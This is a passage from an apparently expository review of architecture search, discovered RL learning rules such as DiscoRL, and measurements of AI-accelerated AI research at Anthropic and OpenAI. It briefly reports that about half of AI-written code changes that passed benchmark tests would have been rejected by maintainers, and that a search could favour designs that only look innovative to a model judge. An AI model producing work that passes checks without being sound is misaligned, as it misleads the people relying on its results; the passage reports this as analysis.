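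Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) tested a robot-control network in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*. It seemed to beat a deeper transformer on the hardest version of a task when they trained it five times. After ten runs the advantage was gone, and four of the runs had failed outright. An architecture search that trained each design only once could easily have selected or rejected this network by chance.

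Repeating long training runs takes a lot of compute. In *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Song and colleagues, 2021), training a small IMPALA network with PPO for 25 million steps took about one GPU-day. At that rate, testing as many candidates as Zoph and Le did would take about 35 GPU-years, with only one run per candidate. Sharing weights helps less than it does with images, because simulating the game takes part of the time.

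DARTS avoids training candidates separately, but it relies on the training error to identify good operations. In image recognition, a lower error usually means a more accurate network. But an agent that never leaves the first room of a game may collect no reward, correctly predict this, and so have almost no prediction error. Miao and colleagues also note that agents train on extra terms, such as a bonus for varied actions, that do not count towards the final score. They therefore tested whether DARTS would work for agents at all.

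### Differentiable search on Procgen

Miao and colleagues tested DARTS with both PPO and Rainbow on Procgen's 16 games, whose levels are procedurally generated. Their baseline was the hand-designed IMPALA network, and they trained each network three times. In one experiment, they searched for a single cell using all 16 games together. Agents with this cell scored up to 2.5 times as much as the IMPALA agents, but only on selected games. The whole process took about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

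Another experiment used a separate DARTS search for each game. The control was the best of three random cells, which took about as long to find as one DARTS search. The table gives normalised scores with PPO for four games and the average over all 16.

| Game | IMPALA network | DARTS | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climber | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Plunder | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Caveflyer | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
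| CoinRun | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average of 16 games | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.489 |

On average, the search only matched the hand-designed network, even though it could fit a cell to each game. With Rainbow, the scores that Miao and colleagues list average about 0.26 for DARTS and 0.29 for the IMPALA network. The 250% figure is therefore a poor guide to what to expect on a new game.

The search did much better than random choice. Miao and colleagues tried 100 random cells on two of the games, and none beat DARTS or the IMPALA network. This differs from Li and Talwalkar's results on images, perhaps because this search space contained many more bad networks. One of the spaces, for example, included tanh, a function that can make deep networks hard to train when they use it too often.

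The training error also contained useful information. During one search on the game Dodgeball, DARTS shifted from 5×5 filters towards 3×3 ones. Miao and colleagues then tested two IMPALA networks that differed only in filter size. After training on 200 levels, the one with 3×3 filters scored 10.2 on new levels and the other scored 5.9. But the search sometimes failed. In one run, the mixed network never learned to play, and the cell it produced could not learn either.

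Miao and colleagues also searched for networks to control simulated robots from images, and the networks they found beat a simple four-layer one. They ran new searches for these tasks rather than testing a cell from Procgen on the robots. Their search across all 16 Procgen games left no unseen games for testing the resulting cell.

### Searches on pendulums, traffic and driving

NAS-DQN changes an agent's network while the agent is learning. *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (Rahmani, Tayefi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a single task, keeping a pendulum upright. The network can have two, three or four layers, with 32, 64 or 128 units each and one of three activation functions, giving 27 possible networks. Every 200 episodes, a controller records the average score and picks the next network, increasingly favouring ones that have done well. The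 agent keeps its weights wherever the old and new networks match.

Rahmani and colleagues compared NAS-DQN with three fixed networks and with a version that picked networks at random, training each agent three times. NAS-DQN learned about three times faster than the fixed networks and ten times faster than the random version. They conclude that adapting the architecture is necessary for the best efficiency, but the experiment is too small to establish that. They tested only 3 of the 27 possible networks as fixed networks, and all three used the same activation function. Training all 27 three times would have taken just 81 runs of a very simple task, and would have shown whether one good fixed network does as well as NAS-DQN.

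In *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a language model to search for a network that combines several kinds of information about road traffic, so that an agent can coordinate self-driving cars among human drivers. The language model starts from an expert's design and proposes changes. The program trains each candidate for 200,000 steps, then gives the language model the average traffic speed, the average reward and a measure of how informative each part of the network was.

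Each search method was allowed 50 candidates, and every experiment was repeated eight times, more than in the other two experiments. The language-model search led to faster traffic than the expert's design, DARTS, ENAS, an evolutionary search and an earlier search that used GPT-4. There was no random-search control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model's choices. The experiments covered only traffic control, and other domains were left to future work.

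In self-driving, *Robust Evolutionary Multi-Objective Network Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning (EMNAS-RL)* (2025) reports a smaller gain from evolution. Evolving a population of 15 networks over 10 generations produced one with a peak reward of 1,190 in simulation after full training, compared with 1,140 for the hand-set network. Agents' scores are usually so noisy that many repeated runs would be needed to be confident in a 4% gain.

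### A language model that builds the search space

All these searches need people to define the search space, and someone has to do this again for each new kind of task. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, hand this job to a language model. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

- **Design.** The model inspects the data, proposes networks together with training settings, and revises its ideas after each round of results. It can test up to 160 networks, each for at most an hour.
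- **Building the space.** The model divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. One slot might hold a block of convolutions that the search could replace with an attention layer.
- **Search.** An evolutionary search tests up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, finding cosmic rays in telescope images and predicting the result of a chess game from a position. None of the tasks involved reinforcement learning. AgentNAS beat the best published results they compared it with on 11 tasks, including some for which experts had designed networks. On seven tasks, the model received no description of the subject, and it identified the subject from the data only for the chess task.

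The cost per task averaged $58 and ranged from $11.64 to $101.78. About $13 of the average went on the language model and the rest on renting eight older GPUs. Zoph and Le's search would cost roughly $22,000 for a single task at the same rental price. Jeong and colleagues' figures exclude repeated runs and control experiments, but they suggest that fitting a network to a new domain no longer requires a large budget or a specialist in that domain.

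Control experiments help to explain the improvement. On a task with tiled photographs, the model's first network had an error of 70%. Tuning only the training settings lowered this to 57%, while also changing the network lowered it to 11%. Architecture mattered more than training settings on four of the other five tasks in this test too, so tuning those settings cannot explain most of the gain here.

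The choice of search method mattered much less than the choice of search space. In the space that the language model had built, random search beat evolution on three of the six tasks and lost on the other three. On the tiled photographs, random search reached an error of 11% after 160 trials in this space, but its error was still 69% after 1,000 trials in an older, much broader space. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the final phase reliably improved the language model's own best design on only three of the six tasks.

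An architecture search would cost more for agents. If each of AgentNAS's 320 trials took one GPU-day, as Miao and colleagues' training runs did, a search would take 40 days on eight GPUs and cost about $620 at the same rental price. Training every candidate three times to reduce noise would raise this to 120 days and nearly $1,900. Many laboratories could afford this, but it would be slow for anyone who wants an agent to learn a new game quickly.

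### Whether the networks found are more general

Architecture searches have so far produced agents that are better suited to particular domains, but these agents do not always outperform those with networks designed by people. None of the experiments tested a network outside the domains used in its search, so they provide no evidence that architecture search makes agents more general.

Image and language researchers have tried this, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues took the cell that DARTS had found on CIFAR-10 and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs. Its error was 26.7%, better than one hand-designed network for mobile devices (29.4%) but slightly worse than another (26.3%). An evolved cell, AmoebaNet-C, did better than all three, at 24.3%. Liu and colleagues also moved a cell from Penn Treebank to another collection of text, where it predicted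 words less well than hand-designed networks did. A found design can therefore remain useful on new data of a similar kind. But each network was trained from scratch on the new data, so at best this is recipe transfer.

Architecture search can also make a network more specialised. For the chess task, one language model proposed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece. Critics of game-playing agents object to this kind of domain-specific design, though here a program produced it. AgentNAS scores each network on a single task, so its scoring does not penalise such a design. Only two things carry over from task to task: the search procedure, which used the same prompts throughout, and the language model's broad knowledge of network design.

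A search could favour more general networks by scoring candidates on tasks they had not trained on. For instance, Miao and colleagues could have searched on 12 of the Procgen games and tested the cell on the other four. Even that would stay within one collection of games and cover only the first part of Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. Measuring how quickly an agent learns an unfamiliar game also takes many more runs than measuring its score on a familiar one, which would worsen the noise and computing demands that already limit these searches.

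## Automated discovery of learning rules and AI-run research

In an architecture search, every candidate network trains with an algorithm chosen beforehand, such as PPO or Rainbow. Some researchers have instead kept the network fixed and searched for a better rule for adjusting its weights. Searching for learning rules is the second part of Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. More recently, language models have begun to propose changes to any part of a system that can be written as code.

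### Learning rules from toy worlds

Researchers developed the standard reinforcement learning algorithms through years of trial and error. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often adapted them from other branches of machine learning, although the algorithms do not suit reinforcement learning especially well.

In the five-square corridor, a person decided that the agent would predict the sum of future rewards, and that it would correct each prediction using the reward it received and its next prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduces Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a method that leaves both decisions to a program. LPG uses a second neural network as the learning rule. This network receives the agent's recent rewards, action probabilities and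 predictions, whose meaning nobody specifies, and outputs targets for the agent to train towards.

The learning rule LPG was trained only in toy environments, where it developed its own substitute for a value function and its own way of updating earlier predictions from later ones. It then trained agents to play Atari games reasonably well, though not as well as the best hand-designed algorithms. Each Atari agent started with random weights, so only the learning rule carried over from the toy environments.

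John Co-Reyes and colleagues took a different approach in 2021. They evolved loss functions, the formulas for the error that an agent tries to minimise. Their program combined basic operations such as adding, squaring and taking a maximum, and scored each formula by training agents on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. One of the best formulas, DQNReg, was

loss = (Q − T)² + 0.1 · Q

Here Q is the agent's value estimate for the action it took, and T is the target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The first term is DQN's ordinary squared error. Adding the second moves the minimum of the loss from Q = T to Q = T − 0.05, so the agent learns to rate its actions slightly below their targets. This is useful because T includes the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is usually too high.

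The shortfalls also add up, because each target contains the next estimate. With a discount of 0.99, they can total 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 points over a long episode. That correction is large if rewards are around 1 but negligible if they are around 1,000, so the formula assumes a certain scale of rewards. Still, DQNReg beat ordinary DQN on several Atari games that were not used in the search.

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), a program learned part of a PPO-like algorithm as a network. Researchers then studied how the network behaved and wrote a formula that has the same main features but is easier to understand.

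### How DiscoRL discovers a rule

LPG had shown that a learned rule could work in games it was not trained on, but it was no match for the best human designs. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) closed this gap with DiscoRL, which they published in *Nature*. They replaced the toy environments with complex games and trained the rule on the experience of hundreds of agents at once. The process has five steps:

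1. Each agent plays in its own environment. It outputs action probabilities, a conventional value estimate for each action, and two sets of extra predictions with no preset meaning. One set depends only on the observation, and the other also depends on the action.
2. A meta-network, shared by all the agents, receives a stretch of each agent's play, including its predictions, rewards and action probabilities. It outputs targets for the agent's policy and extra predictions.
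3. Each agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.
4. The program works out how changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' returns after 20 of these updates, then adjusts the meta-network in the direction that raises them.
5. The process repeats, with new agents replacing old ones from time to time. At the end, the program freezes the meta-network, which is now the discovered learning rule.

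Leaving out the terms for the conventional predictions, the error that each agent minimises in step 3 is

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z)

where π is the policy, y and z are the two sets of extra predictions, the hats mark the meta-network's targets, and D measures the mismatch between an output and its target. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are meaningless and the agents learn nothing useful from them.

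Step 4 depends on a calculation called a meta-gradient. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) explains that most update rules are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in the rule would change the agent's weights after one update or a whole sequence of updates.

For example, suppose an agent has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and the meta-network has a single weight η, which it uses as the target for θ. Each update moves θ halfway to η, so after two updates θ = 0.75η. Let the agent's return be −(θ − 10)², which is highest when θ is 10. If η is 4, the agent ends up with θ = 3. At that point, the return rises by 14 for each unit increase in θ, and θ rises by 0.75 for each unit increase in η. The meta-gradient is therefore 14 × 0.75 = 10.5, so the program increases η.

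In a real game, the program cannot differentiate through the environment, so it has to estimate from the agents' play how their weights affect their returns. It does this with a conventional reinforcement-learning method, so a method that people designed still trains the discovered rule.

Looking only 20 updates ahead may also bias the search against rules that slow an agent down at first but make it much stronger later, since a full training run contains many thousands of updates. DiscoRL reduces this problem by training on agents at different stages of learning, but each calculation still covers only a short part of an agent's training.

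### How well DiscoRL's rules transfer

Oh and colleagues discovered two main rules, each named after the number of environments used to train it.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Unseen test environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | Procgen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same Atari games, plus Procgen's 16 games and DMLab-30's 30 tasks | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

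On Atari, agents trained with Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean human-normalised score of 13.86, ahead of MuZero and the other published methods in the comparison. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results. It prevents a few huge scores from dominating, but it also leaves out the games an agent plays worst. The figure therefore does not show whether Disco57 could match Agent57 in beating the human benchmark in all 57 games.

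Procgen, the collection of games with generated levels, is a better test of the rule because Disco57 had trained only on Atari. Disco57 outperformed the published methods on Procgen, including MuZero and PPO. It was also competitive in Crafter, a survival game. In NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, though the agent received no special knowledge of the game. These games differ from Atari in their observations and available actions, so the results are some of the strongest evidence of recipe transfer for any reinforcement-learning method.

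Disco103, which was discovered using more environments than Disco57, did better on the unseen games and reached human level in Crafter. Its discovery also used more experience and compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The kind of environment mattered too. When Oh and colleagues ran the discovery process on grid worlds similar to LPG's, the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. Simple grid worlds may lack problems that a rule has to solve in harder games, such as learning from images.

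The extra predictions had acquired useful meanings by the end. Some predicted large rewards, and others changes in how evenly the agent would spread its choices among actions. An ordinary value estimate combines all future rewards into one number, so it cannot distinguish a large reward coming soon from many small ones spread over the rest of the game.

Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPUv3 cores, or 65,536 core-hours. At the hardware speed and utilisation assumed earlier for AlphaStar, that is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixteenth of what OpenAI Five used for weight updates. The agents played around 600 million steps of each Atari game. Oh and colleagues liken this to running three ordinary experiments on all 57 games, probably fewer than people would need to develop a competitive rule by hand. The comparison leaves out the work of developing DiscoRL itself.

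People chose the agent's network, and DiscoRL's search for a learning rule did not change it. DiscoRL's success is therefore evidence that much of an agent's performance depends on things other than architecture. The network also limits what the learning rule can do. For example, an agent with no memory cannot recall a key it saw ten minutes ago, whatever its training targets are.

Each new game also needs its own training run from random weights, so an agent trained on NetHack with a discovered rule still cannot play Sokoban. In the formula S / n + a, S is the shared compute used for discovery, and a is the compute used to train each specialist. If Disco57 saved 1,000 core-hours per run, it would make up for the compute used to discover it after 66 runs. This could be very worthwhile for a laboratory that trains many agents. Others can avoid most of the shared compute because DeepMind has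 released the trained weights of Disco103.

### Language models as designers

DiscoRL can change the parameters of its meta-network but not its own code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over programs instead. People supply a working program and an automatic way of scoring it. A Gemini model receives some of the best programs found so far and proposes edits. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, scores them and keeps a varied collection of good ones for later rounds.

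A language model can write a type of layer that nobody listed in advance, which removes much of the need to define a search space by hand. But people still have to supply the scoring function, so AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can measure success.

AlphaEvolve improved on AlphaTensor's results in matrix multiplication. For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. It also made one of the programs used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%, so this program accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. Shortening training frees some compute for other research, but it does not make the trained model better at learning unfamiliar tasks.

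ASI-Arch, another system from 2025, did search for architectures. Yixiu Liu and colleagues described it in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. One language-model agent proposed new networks and wrote the code, another fixed errors and ran the experiments, and a third analysed the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours, and its developers claimed 106 state-of-the-art designs.

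All of these are forms of linear attention, which needs less computation than the attention in ordinary transformers. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between words in ordinary attention, but only doubles the work in linear attention. Better linear attention would help agents that need a long memory. However, ASI-Arch started from an existing linear-attention network and did not search the much larger range of possible architectures.

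The number of winning designs is weak evidence of progress. If 400 new networks were exactly as good as the original and each was trained once, random variation between training runs would still put about 200 of them ahead of it. The size of the gains matters more than the count, and ASI-Arch's gains were small, in models that were small by current standards. Its selection score also included a language model's rating of each design, so the search could favour networks that merely looked innovative. The code is public, so other researchers can retrain the best designs several times at larger sizes, which would be a much better test than finding more designs of the same kind.

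The control experiments with AgentNAS are clearer evidence that language models can design useful networks, though AgentNAS fitted each network to a single task.

Public competitions can also help identify which changes matter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Each record comes with code, so others can check whether it changed the architecture or the update rule, or only made the calculation faster. An April 2026 analysis separates the human contributions to the speedrun from those of AI agents. It appears in *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

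Automatic scores can still overstate an agent's contribution. In another of these notes, from March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in a common programming benchmark. A search that keeps whatever passes a test would have kept these changes too.

### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

Language models now help with most stages of AI development. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether they speed up the whole process at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between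 March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
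| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's version of the index may have underrated the company's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to public benchmarks than other companies do, so an index based on everyone's models may understate Anthropic's recent gains.

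News reports on the speed of AI development sometimes left out what kinds of tasks had been measured. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

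METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If this means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but says causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Better training methods are one possible cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had improved faster than a single straight trend since 2023 would predict. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. The switch to reasoning models brought an immediate jump, followed by progress two to three times faster. METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so the switch cannot explain all of the later acceleration. It does show that people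 can speed up progress by changing the training method, without a new type of network.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the public figures only part of a stronger case. He notes that the released models alone could suggest that progress jumped once without becoming faster overall, but adding the unreleased ones makes this explanation much less plausible. METR says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

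An earlier estimate was based on how much code Anthropic's staff produced. The company had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, though some METR colleagues disagreed. Converting code into research output requires an assumption about how much the rest of the job matters. If research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. The calculation also assumes each line is worth as much as before, which would be false if AI agents write longer programs to do the same thing.

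### OpenAI's records of agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

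The same work classified the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents were doing more in every phase, especially in giving technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

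OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up, measures how well agents work unaided. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing code to run finished models.

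Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these records to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. One such forecast implied that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. An agent that completes nearly half of its three-hour tasks may reach 80% reliability only on much shorter ones.

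Some of this gap may arise because real work includes impossible tasks, which benchmark designers normally remove. Researchers cannot always tell in advance whether an idea will work. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of real work than about the agents' ability on clearly defined problems. It is also compatible with METR's result, since Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while agents at other companies remain unreliable on messier tasks.

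Neither METR's estimate nor OpenAI's records isolate the effect of architecture. The index rises whether a model improves because of a new network, better data, more reinforcement learning or a corrected bug. OpenAI's "design" phase covers research ideas and engineering plans of every kind. Much of the work that agents do best, such as watching a training run for errors, would be just as useful if the network design stayed fixed.

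### From better learners to general intelligence

The argument that search will lead to general intelligence usually has two steps. Search finds better learners, and those learners then improve the search, until some system can learn almost anything. DiscoRL provides good evidence for the first step, at least for games, but none for the second, because its improved agents play games and cannot help design the next meta-network.

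Language models can help with the next round, which makes them more relevant to the second step. AlphaEvolve used Gemini to speed up Gemini's own training, and METR's estimate suggests that this kind of feedback may already be substantial across a whole company. Whether it continues depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. If each round makes research 20% faster, ten rounds make it about six times as fast, but if the gain starts at 20% and halves each round, research never reaches 1.5 times its original speed.

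In a July METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether that feedback could sustain itself. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. OpenAI is more cautious about its own measurements. As agents take over the easier tasks, the remaining tasks will take up more of researchers' time, and compute may limit progress as other bottlenecks disappear. This continues the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson, who argued mainly from the example of Go, but now with measurements from inside AI companies.

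Faster research could also produce systems that are better only at what the researchers measure. DiscoRL's score was the return in games that people chose, and ASI-Arch's came mostly from language benchmarks. Neither search rewarded an agent for learning an unforeseen task from very little experience. Researchers could adapt DiscoRL to test this by rewarding the meta-network for how well agents play after only 100,000 steps, then trying the finished rule on games that other people designed after the search ended. Running the same search with several fixed networks would also show how much of any improvement depended on the architecture.
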